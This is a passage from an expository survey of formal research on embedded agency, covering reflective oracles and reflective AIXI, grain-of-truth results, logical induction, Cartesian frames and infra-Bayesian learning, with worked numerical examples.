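Only 0.3 works, so *N* outputs 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle must return 1 for $O(N, 0.6)$ and 0 for $O(N, 0.8)$.

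### Why such an oracle exists

The same example illustrates the idea behind the existence proof. Let *q* be a trial value for the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that *N* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. The definition requires the answer 1 if *q* is below 0.3 and the answer 0 if *q* is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. On a graph of the allowed probability against *q*, these values form a vertical line at 0.3 that connects the two levels. The graph is therefore unbroken and must cross the diagonal, where the allowed probability equals *q*. Without randomization, the graph would have a gap at 0.3, and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting the graph.

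Fallenstein and colleagues apply this argument to all machines and all questions at once. They imagine an infinite table with a trial probability for every answer and every machine's output, and a rule for revising the table. The rule replaces each answer's probability with one that the definition permits, and each output's probability with the value that follows from one step of the machine's computation. For example, if the machine's first step is a fair coin flip, the new value is the average of the entries for the two machines it could become. If the first step is a call to the oracle, the average is weighted by the trial probability of each answer.

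A table that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists, but the proof gives no method for finding one.

### Agents that ask one question

An agent with this oracle can make its decision with a single call. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the world as a program *W* that contains the agent's own program. They also assume a program $W_A(a)$ that gives the outcome if something replaced the agent's output with action *a*. With a utility function *u* between 0 and 1, they define a machine *E* that outputs 1 with probability

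$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(W_A(1))]-\mathbb{E}[u(W_A(0))]+1\big)$$

This is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better than action 0. The agent therefore calls $O(E, 1/2)$ and takes whichever action the oracle returns. Suppose action 0 pays \$20, action 1 pays \$15, and utility is dollars divided by 100. $E$ then outputs 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.475, so the oracle must return 0, and the agent gets the \$20.

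The agent never runs the world program, so it can't get stuck in a loop, even if the world contains other agents that are asking about the agent itself. When several such agents interact, their choices always form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

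Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle makes both choose the left and another makes both choose the right. The drivers coordinate through their shared oracle, without having learned anything about each other.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI with an oracle

These agents start with beliefs about the world, so the construction does not explain how they could learn. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, combined the oracle with the standard models of learning. The environments in those models "can't contain other equally powerful systems", which they considered a fundamental flaw. To fix this, they let the hypotheses call the oracle too. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of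 Truth Problem*, worked out the details and supplied missing proofs.

The hypotheses are all probabilistic programs that may call one fixed reflective oracle. Each takes the history so far as input and outputs the next symbol. As in Solomonoff's model, some of these programs sometimes run forever, but the oracle can fill in the missing probability. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.5 and 0 for every threshold above 0.7, but it can switch from 1 to 0 anywhere in between. A binary search finds a crossover point, perhaps 0.6, which becomes the program's probability of outputting 1. This makes the probabilities for every hypothesis add up to 1.

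The reasoner's prediction is a weighted average of these hypotheses:

$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

Here *h* is the history, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $e_t$ is the next percept, and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ after that history. A program with access to the oracle can also produce this average, so once the oracle has filled in any missing probability, the predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

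A program can try to defeat the predictor by always printing the less likely bit, which it looks for by asking the oracle whether the predictor gives a 1 more than probability 1/2. But the predictor now gives this program positive weight, so the predictor's forecasts must converge to the program's true probabilities. Whenever a forecast differs from 1/2, the program prints the less likely bit with certainty, and the forecast is off by more than 1/2. With probability 1, this happens only finitely many times. After that, every forecast is exactly 1/2, the oracle answers at random, and the program's bits are, in the limit, fair coin flips.

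The oracle also removes AIXI's difficulty with ties between actions. The agent queries the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with probability $(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1)/2$, where $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ are the best expected rewards after actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If one action is better, the oracle's answer must identify it. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, since either action is optimal. An optimal policy is therefore also a program with access to the oracle, so a world that contains a second reflective AIXI is now an ordinary hypothesis with positive weight.

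### The grain-of-truth theorem

Game theorists had been looking for a large set of policies that would also contain the players' best responses to their beliefs about that set. Before this work they knew only small examples. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The set contains every policy of the form "cooperate until step *t*, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", including the version that never defects first. A player's best response to any prior over this set is also in the set. This is no longer true if tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) is added.

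Leike and colleagues proved that the programs with access to a reflective oracle form a large set of this kind. The set contains every computable policy, as well as an optimal policy for a Bayesian agent with any lower semicomputable prior over the corresponding environments. A Bayesian agent can therefore have a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents as powerful as itself.

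They also showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, and described a program whose guesses converge to that oracle's answers. The program works through an infinite list of all possible questions. At stage *k*, it looks for approximate answers to the first *k* questions, where each answer is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. At stage 3, for example, each of the three questions has nine possible values, which gives 729 candidates. The program tests a candidate by running the machines in those questions for *k* steps and checking whether any answer already violates the definition. If the candidate passes, the program tries to extend it to the next question with finer values. If no extension passes, it backtracks.

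Since a reflective oracle exists, rounding its answers gives a path that the program can follow forever. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the program revises its choice there only finitely many times. Its answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell when.

This oracle therefore can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to calculate, rather than ask, how the oracle would answer a question about that same machine, and then deterministically do the opposite. No reflective oracle could answer that question correctly. With a suitable oracle, reflective AIXI is limit computable. Leike and Hutter had shown that the original infinite-horizon AIXI sometimes is not, so in this sense reflective AIXI is easier to compute, even though its hypotheses can include the agent itself.

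A grain of truth guarantees good predictions of what actually happens, but the agent may still act badly. Leike and colleagues imagine two Bayesian agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the time. The other always plays heads and wins one third of the time. Each has a *dogmatic* prior, which assigns a high probability to never receiving a reward again if the agent departs from its routine. Winning a third of the rounds is better than probably never being rewarded again, so the second agent never tries anything else, although it could win every round by exploiting the first agent's pattern.

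*Thompson sampling* avoids this. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again, which makes it explore enough to learn. If all agents do so, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of its best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents. The result covers only the situations that the agents reach, since they can't learn about the rest. A later forum post, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage*, called reflective oracles significant progress but asked for gentler exploration, because Thompson sampling gives up a great deal of reward before it converges.

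### The 2025 extension

The 2016 paper also stated that a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer would apply immediately to its agents. According to the theorem, if Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game know their own payoffs, see each other's moves, and have beliefs that contain a grain of truth, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues pointed out that the 2016 paper had neither stated this application quite correctly nor proved it. Leike and Taylor, two of the 2016 paper's three authors, also coauthored the 2025 paper.

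The missing piece was a single strategy ζ that represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For each strategy in the set, ζ gives every series of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. Constructing such a ζ within the set is difficult because simplicity weights usually add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that refers to its own code and queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities. A player who expects opponents to play ζ has a best response in the set, and ζ gives weight to that response. The theorem then applies without the 2016 paper's assumption that players know their opponents are Bayesian.

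The players learn to randomize even though a Bayesian never gains by doing so. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost exclusively about the next round come close to playing heads half the time. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued in 2001 that this kind of learning generally fails. They added a small random real number to each payoff, so that two actions are almost never exactly equal in value and rational players stop randomizing. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable and so cannot include arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

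For unknown games, they keep the 2016 result and prove it more fully, using an oracle that handles any finite set of symbols instead of only bits. The game may be one infinitely long interaction that never repeats, and the players may start out unaware that other players exist. The same strategies work in every computable game and are limit computable.

### What the oracle leaves out

These results remove the obstacle that kept AIXI from considering hypotheses that include itself, but they provide only part of what Soares wanted from a theory of naturalized induction. Reflective oracles give the reasoner and the world the same unlimited computing power, so they do not help a reasoner that is smaller than its world. Limit computability does not solve this problem, because it puts no bound on how long the approximation takes.

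The agents also need to share an oracle, because different reflective oracles can complete the same program in different ways and select different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption hard to justify for separate players, although they suggest that members of a common culture might come close to it. The assumption makes more sense for one agent that uses the same oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. The agent can learn about a world that contains no oracle, since the set includes every ordinary computable environment.

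Reflective AIXI also keeps AIXI's fixed channels for actions and percepts. Fallenstein and colleagues put the agent's program inside the world program, but they take as given $W_A(a)$, the description of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Finding that description in a world made only of physics was one of Soares's open problems.

Reflective oracles also leave the anvil problem unsolved. A hypothesis can describe an anvil crushing a robot that runs reflective AIXI, but the oracle evaluates the agent's policy outside the events described, so none of them can damage the policy.

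### A market in mathematical statements

An embedded reasoner also has to think about computations it can't finish. MIRI had called this problem logical uncertainty in its agenda, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial solution.

"Logical Induction" uses the 87,653rd decimal digit of π to show why standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about logical facts. If a statement A implies a statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the digit is a 7", so an ideal Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

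Garrabrant and his coauthors treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. For example, by day *n* the process might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

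A *trader* is a strategy that looks at the prices each day and buys or sells shares. Its holdings have a possible value for each way of assigning true and false to statements that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these possible values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without bound over time, so that it risks a finite amount and can make unlimited profits. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. A trader is polynomial-time if the running time of its calculations on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

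Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader will have spent \$5 on shares worth \$10. Its possible net worth never fell below −\$4.50 and now grows by 50 cents a day, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. If shares in one statement cost 20 cents and shares in another cost 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for a total of \$5. Once the deductive process publishes a proof that at least one of the statements is true, the twenty shares are worth at least \$10, even if no one can prove which one is true.

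Self-reference causes trouble here as well. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders can then profit by buying it below 50 cents or selling it at 50 cents or more. The definition avoids this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between. Random answers solve the same kind of problem for reflective oracles.

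The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices each day to keep it from profiting.

### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the other results are proved by showing that a trader could exploit a market that lacked the property in question. For example, the price of every statement must converge, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey all the rules of probability, with every theorem at \$1 and every disprovable statement at \$0.

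An algorithm can easily satisfy that requirement, though slowly, by pricing every statement at zero until a proof appears. A logical inductor is faster because it learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. Running the program on input *n* would prove the claim for that input, but might take until long after day *n*. Even so, the price the inductor sets on day *n* for the claim about input *n* approaches \$1 as *n* grows. If that price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, collect the dollar and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might begin to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

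When there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns frequencies. For example, some digits of π are so far out that no method with a similar running time can predict them. The probability the inductor assigns to such a digit being a 7 approaches 10% long before anyone could calculate the digit.

A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. It never becomes completely certain about a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved. If the price of shares in such a statement fell towards zero, a trader could buy one for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. The trader would spend no more than \$1 in total on an unlimited number of shares, which would never become worthless because the statement can't be disproved.

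### Reasoning about a world too large to simulate

The main benefit for an embedded reasoner is that it can use a hypothesis without running it. Soares's time-limited predictor had to run its hypotheses, so it ruled out every world that contained the predictor. A logical inductor can assign a probability to "this program's millionth output is a 1" even if the program is far too large to run, and change that probability as it finds patterns in similar programs. The program can be one that simulates the inductor. Observations can also be added as new axioms about statements that the original theory leaves open. In the limit, a logical inductor predicts at least as well as Solomonoff's prior, up to a constant.

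The guarantees provide very little information about prices on any particular day. The prices of a series of statements eventually become accurate, but this may take extremely long, and a single important statement could have an inaccurate price for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as inefficient and impractical. They wanted it to play the role that Solomonoff induction plays for ordinary prediction.

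A logical inductor has no location in the world it reasons about. It receives a list of theorems, and nothing in the criterion connects that list to a camera or a memory chip. It could assign a probability to a statement about a physical machine that computes its prices, but someone would still have to specify which events in that machine count as its evidence. Naturalized induction therefore still needs a bridge hypothesis or a replacement for one.

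A logical inductor also has no goals and takes no actions. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the algorithm does not choose what to think about. An agent could use its probabilities to compare actions, but the agent would need a separate account of what would happen if it took an action that its own algorithm will not take. The logical induction criterion also ignores the physical effects of computing the prices, so meeting it would not help an agent in Soares's Heating Up game recognize that thinking too hard could destroy the prizes.

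## 2017 to 2020: Embedded agency and the agent's boundary

Logical induction dealt with only one of the difficulties of reasoning from inside the world. In 2018, MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant described these difficulties together in a series of posts called "Embedded Agency". They turned the series into a paper in early 2019 and substantially revised every version in August 2020.

Demski and Garrabrant call their embedded agent Emmy. Unlike Alexei, their video game player, she lives in the world she is trying to change, is made of the same material as everything else in it, and is much smaller than it. They write that they don't understand how she evaluates her options, models the world and herself, or breaks down and solves problems. They sort these puzzles into four groups.

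*Decision theory* is about how Emmy should choose. Alexei can try out each action on his model of the game, but Emmy is part of what she models and may be able to work out what she is going to do. Suppose an agent can take either \$5 or \$10 and knows that it will take the \$5. From the false premise that it takes the \$10, it can prove anything, including that it would end up with nothing, and that conclusion becomes its reason for taking the \$5. Occasional random actions would show the agent what each choice leads to, but the results can differ from those of taking the same action as a policy. For example, a security guard who steals only on rare, random occasions may still get hired because the interviewer can't foresee the theft, while a guard who steals as a matter of policy will not.

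*Robust delegation* is about trust in a smarter successor. Someone visiting a new city plans the route but not every footstep, and relies on their later self for the rest. To an embedded agent, its later self is another part of the environment, so keeping its own goals stable is much the same problem as building a helper that shares them. Demski and Garrabrant also consider the helper's side, asking how a very capable AI could assist a toddler whose goals may not make sense.

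*Subsystem alignment* is about conflict among the agent's parts. For example, an agent that builds houses should not create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. The danger is greater when an automatic search finds the parts than when someone designs them.

The remaining group, *embedded world-models*, is about how Emmy can represent a world that includes her. It contains most of what Soares had called naturalized induction.

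### A map inside its territory

Unlike an agent larger than its environment, Emmy can't store an exact model of her world. A complete model would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI is much bigger than its world, so it offers little guidance to an agent that is smaller than its world. They are not only objecting that AIXI is too slow to run, since they, like Soares, would accept a solution that no computer could run.

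Emmy's hypotheses will normally not include the true world, so realizability fails. This affects her choices as well as her predictions. For example, a basketball coach who picks players by height will find that, on average, they play worse than their height suggested, because the tallest players are not better by as much as they are taller. A Bayesian estimate corrects for this, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that it can be trusted only if the prior includes the true relationship between height and ability. In 2020, researchers began to publish a formal theory of learning for worlds outside the learner's hypotheses.

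Emmy's map is also part of the territory, so drawing it can change what it is supposed to show. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker who must show the final route of an unfinished road. The construction crew will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be correct, however much the mapmaker knows about roads. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure if each player can predict the other better than chance. Reflective oracles remove the paradox, as they do in Matching Pennies, but they require unlimited computing power.

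A small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions of its world, and still be logically uncertain about nearly everything in it. This uncertainty makes evidence hard to weigh. Suppose Emmy can't work out whether her theory gives an observation a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. If she then makes the observation, she doesn't know whether it counts for or against the theory.

No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a computable prior over mathematics contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant report that if an embedded agent starts with such a prior and updates it whenever it proves something, its beliefs swing wildly when they should settle down. They consider logical induction an early attempt at a better approach.

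### Tables, chairs and atoms

A reasoner with limited computing power can't think about everything in terms of particles. It needs *high-level models*, which contain things like tables and chairs, and it has to decide when to switch to a more detailed model. Standard probability theory gives little help with this. The models may also contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, because the high-level model is meant only as an approximation, or it may mean that one of the models needs revising.

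This matters most when the agent's goals depend on a model it later gives up. An agent has an *ontological crisis*, a term from a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc, when it adopts a better model of the world and finds that the things it valued are not in it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. People can therefore keep their values when their theory of physics changes. Someone who wanted a comfortable chair in 1900 would still have wanted one after learning about quantum mechanics.

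Soares's diamond maker is more vulnerable to a change in its model of physics, because his definition of diamond refers directly to atoms and their bonds. A goal stated in high-level terms might survive such a change better, but the agent would then need an account of how its high-level and low-level models fit together. Demski and Garrabrant don't have one, and they also don't know what should happen to values when the high-level model itself changes.

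"Embedded Agency" uses the name "naturalized induction" for only one problem on its list, learning models of the world that include oneself. It mentions Bensinger's bridge hypotheses but says it is unclear whether they are the right approach, and remarks that babies don't seem to learn that way. It also cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere", because each hypothesis about the universe describes it as if from the outside.

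### From a scoring rule to a survey

Demski and Garrabrant call their list largely a "refactoring" of MIRI's earlier agenda. Compared with what MIRI's researchers were asking for by 2015, it looks like this:

| Question in 2015 | Treatment in "Embedded Agency" |
|---|---|
| Which possible worlds should count, and what does it mean for one to contain the reasoner? | Partly there, as the problem of realizability, but with no request for a definition of "contain" |
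| How should one score a reasoner that its world can change? | Absent |
| Which prior favors simple worlds? | Absent as an open question |
| How do physical events relate to the reasoner's data? | Still there, with new doubts about bridge hypotheses |
| How can it reason about worlds too large to compute? | Still there, with more on why it makes ordinary evidence hard to weigh |
| What would happen if the agent acted differently? | Now part of decision theory |
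| Where in a model are the things its goals refer to? | Still there, in a wider form that covers models at several levels |

The survey discusses self-reference at greater length and adds conflicts between levels of description. It also lists anthropic reasoning, or how an agent should account for the number of copies of itself that exist. Soares had mentioned a related question only as one that a good formalization might help answer.

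The main loss is the scoring rule Soares wanted, a counterpart to Solomonoff's that would let researchers compare two proposals and prove that one of them was the best possible. Demski and Garrabrant ask for a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations as strong as those Bayesian theory provides for agents outside it, but they don't specify a test that would show when someone has found it. Reflective oracles help with self-reference and logical induction helps with logical uncertainty, but the survey provides no way to measure how much progress the two together have made on the whole problem.

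It may have been too early for a scoring rule, because scoring an embedded predictor requires specifying which events in the world count as its predictions. That requires a boundary between agent and world, and the survey treats how to draw that boundary as an unsolved problem.

The purpose of the work changed along with its form. Soares and Fallenstein had presented these questions as worth understanding in order to make AI safe. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in the series, presents them as intellectual puzzles. Demski and Garrabrant worry that developers will build powerful systems while still using concepts of agency that don't fit agents inside the world. They say they don't imagine that a future AI will cause a disaster by being "bad at counterfactuals".

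### Which object is the agent?

The survey borrows one description of the bridge problem from Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 post *Naturalized induction*, which calls it a mismatch between "mental stuff", such as numbers and strings of data, and "physics stuff", such as atoms. The post shows that how an agent handles this mismatch can change what it does.

He considers two standard theories of choice. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects. An EDT agent with observations *o* chooses

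$$\arg\max_a \sum_m P(m\mid a,o)\,U(m)$$

where *m* ranges over models of the world, *a* is an action and *U* is the agent's utility function. A CDT agent uses a similar formula but replaces the ordinary conditional probability with a causal one.

The agent has to work out how probable each model is, given what it has observed. Suppose five models are equally likely at first. Two of them contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that observes *o*. The agent can rule out these three, which leaves two models with probability 1/2 each. To do this, it has to search each model for something that observes *o*. That is easy if a world contains only rocks, but nobody has a general rule for recognizing an observer in a description of atoms.

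Oesterheld gives two examples in which the answer matters. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If the first agent presses her button, she creates 1 unit of utility. If the second presses hers, she creates −50. You know that the first agent is you. In One Button Per World, the two agents live in two different possible worlds, only one of which is real, and the payoffs are the same. You know that the agent in the first world is you. The right choice depends on whether the other agent counts as you as well:

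| | The other agent counts as you | The other agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent, CDT | Don't press | Press |
| One Button Per Agent, EDT | Don't press | Don't press |
| One Button Per World, CDT or EDT | Don't press | Press |

In One Button Per Agent, EDT recommends never pressing, because the agents are so similar that if one presses, the other probably will too, for a total of −49. In One Button Per World, what both theories recommend depends on the bridge. If the agent in the second world isn't you, your existence rules out that world, and the button is safe. If she might be you, the second world remains possible, and a 2% probability is enough to make pressing a bad choice.

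Oesterheld doubts that anyone can build a correct bridge. He suspects there is no objective fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm, since no test could settle it. Even if we say that a process implements a program to the extent that their outputs match, matching outputs don't show that two processes have similar experiences. For example, merge sort and insertion sort, two methods of sorting a list, always give the same output but work very differently inside.

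He therefore considers a way to avoid the question. The agent adds an imaginary, non-physical copy of itself to every model of the world and pretends to be that copy. It never has to find itself among the atoms, and it reasons about the physical world through the correlation between the copy's choices and physical events. This works for EDT but fails for CDT, because the imaginary copy has no physical effects and every action therefore looks equally good. EDT also behaves strangely in One Button Per World, where the agent refuses to press even if the second world obviously contains nothing like it, because it no longer treats its own existence as evidence.

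Wei Dai commented that his updateless decision theory already avoided bridges in this way. Oesterheld replied that he knew of no full formal specification of that theory. Another reader objected that if there is no fact about which algorithms exist, there can be no objectively correct decision theory either. Oesterheld partly agreed and suggested that decision theories might resemble priors or goals, which also have no ultimate justification. His examples show that an agent's choices can depend on its bridge, but he only suspects that no bridge is objectively correct.

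### Cartesian frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) instead treats the division between agent and environment as one of many ways to describe the same world. In a summary quoted in MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020), Garrabrant describes the idea as reasoning like Judea Pearl's about objects like those of game theory, with a motivation like Hutter's. Pearl, a computer scientist, showed how to infer causes from a table of probabilities. Garrabrant similarly uses a table of outcomes to infer what an agent can control and observe.

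Let *W* be a set of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* over *W* consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair:

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot: A\times E\to W$$

In Garrabrant's simplest example, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the environment determines the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
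| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

The four entries are complete worlds. For example, *ur* is the world in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains.

A property of the world is a set of entries. The agent can *ensure* a property if some row lies entirely inside the set, and it can *prevent* the property if some row lies entirely outside. It *controls* a property if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry, which holds in *ur*, *us* and *ns*, but it can't prevent this, because the sun may shine.

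The agent can *observe* a property if its choice can depend on it. More precisely, for any two rows there must be a row that has the same result as one of them when the property holds and the same result as the other when it doesn't. The agent in the table can't observe rain, because no row contains *ur* and *ns*. Suppose we add two rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only if it rains | *ur* | *ns* |
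| Umbrella only if it is sunny | *nr* | *us* |

The agent can now observe rain. The frame has no input channel, and the agent's ability to observe consists entirely of its options.

In a frame, an agent can never observe what it controls. Suppose in some column one row leads to a world with a certain property and another row to a world without it. If the agent could observe the property, it would have an option that makes the property false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is impossible. So the environment alone must determine everything the agent observes. Garrabrant takes this as a hint about how to derive time from a frame, since an agent usually observes things that come before the things it controls.

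A frame can also include worlds where the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a third column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, so every row in that column leads to the same world. The agent then controls nothing, because it can't prevent the meteor, but it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

The boundary can also move. Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table makes the weather the agent. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a corporation, which is one agent at one level of description and many at another. A personal assistant may be a *subagent* of both the sales department and the whole company. Game theory normally divides the world into separate players, so it can't easily represent overlapping agents. An agent that has committed to a course of action also counts as a subagent of its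 earlier self, which had more options.

What an agent controls depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose we describe each world in the original umbrella table only by whether the agent gets wet:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | dry | dry |
| No umbrella | wet | dry |

In this coarser frame the agent controls nothing. It can make sure that it stays dry but not that it gets wet. The description no longer includes the umbrella, which the agent controlled before.

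Frames thus formalize the idea that the Cartesian boundary belongs to a description of the world. They don't require a fixed pair of channels or an agent that persists through time. One can also compare different boundaries by drawing several frames over the same worlds and studying how they are related, which helps with Soares's worry about a shifting boundary.

However, the theory assumes an answer to another of his questions, that of what it means for a deterministic agent to do something other than what it does. Garrabrant takes free choice among options as basic, so someone has to supply those options, the rows, before the theory can be applied. The theory has no rule for finding a robot's options from only the physics of the room it is in, or for preferring a frame around the robot to one around the air.

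It is also not a theory of learning, because a frame contains no prior over worlds and no rule for updating one. The umbrella table has a column for rain, but the agent can't use it to work out how likely rain is or to learn from yesterday's weather. Garrabrant wanted to describe what agents could do, and left their goals and actual behavior for later.

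## From 2020: Learning when no hypothesis is true

An agent smaller than its world can't count on having the true world among its hypotheses, a problem called non-realizability. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a theory of learning for such agents, called *infra-Bayesianism*. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first of their forum posts, presents the theory as a way to solve this problem. A hypothesis in this theory can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, so it can be true even if the agent could never describe the whole world.

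### A rule for half of the bits

Kosoy explained the idea in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the learner to describe. The learner should be able to discover the rule for the even bits without understanding the odd ones.

A Bayesian learner can fail at this. Suppose it has two hypotheses. According to the first, the even bits are always 0 and each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.9. According to the second, every bit is a fair coin flip. If the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits all turn out to be 1, each pair of bits has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second. After ten pairs, the evidence favors the second by about 9,500 to 1. The learner now thinks the next even bit is almost equally likely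 to be 0 or 1, although every even bit so far has been 0. It lost a correct belief about the even bits because the hypothesis containing that belief was wrong about the odd bits.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" is the set of all distributions that give this rule probability 1. In some of them the odd bits are coin flips, in others they are all 1, and in others no computer could produce them. So no sequence of odd bits can count against the hypothesis.

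The sets have to be *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and *closed*, which ensures that a worst member exists. Such a set is called a *credal set*. For a single coin, a credal set is an interval, such as a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. The uncertainty inside a set is *Knightian*, meaning that the learner doesn't assign probabilities to the members, though it does have an ordinary prior over the hypotheses. Economists and statisticians already used credal sets, and Kosoy says the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is applying them to reinforcement learning theory.

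In a second interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, asked what an agent would lose if it averaged over the set. One difficulty Kosoy raised is that it isn't clear how to do this when the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions. Any average would also be a single distribution, so it would make definite predictions about the odd bits. Suppose it treats them as fair coin flips. Someone who knows the sequence then offers the learner a ticket for 40 cents that pays \$1 if the next odd bit is 1, but makes the offer only when that bit will be 0. The learner buys the ticket because it expects to gain 10 cents on average, and it loses 40 cents each time. It can learn to distrust the seller only if one of its hypotheses describes how the seller behaves. An agent that makes no prediction about the odd bits declines the ticket because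 it could lose 40 cents.

Kosoy's broader complaint is that a Bayesian with limited computing power is certain the world is simple enough for it to compute, because it considers only hypotheses it can compute.

Infra-Bayesianism still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one of the agent's sets of distributions must contain the true one. This is much easier to satisfy. The set of all distributions always contains the true one but yields no predictions, so what the agent can achieve depends on whether a narrower set also contains it.

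### Choosing by the worst case

To evaluate a choice under a hypothesis, the agent uses the *worst-case expectation*. If Ψ is a credal set and *f* is the payoff, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

For each action, the agent calculates the expected payoff under every distribution μ in the set and takes the lowest. It then chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

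Suppose a slot machine has two arms. Arm A pays \$1 with a probability that may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and may change from one pull to the next. Arm B pays \$1 with a fixed probability of 0.45.

| | Worst case | Middle of the range | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | \$0.40 | \$0.50 | \$0.60 |
| Arm B | \$0.45 | \$0.45 | \$0.45 |

The infra-Bayesian agent pulls B, which guarantees it an average of 45 cents. A Bayesian who considers every probability in the range equally likely pulls A and expects 50 cents. The Bayesian does better if A's probability is in fact spread evenly over the range, but the infra-Bayesian does better if something is pushing that probability down to 0.4, perhaps in response to the agent's own choices.

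### Updating on evidence

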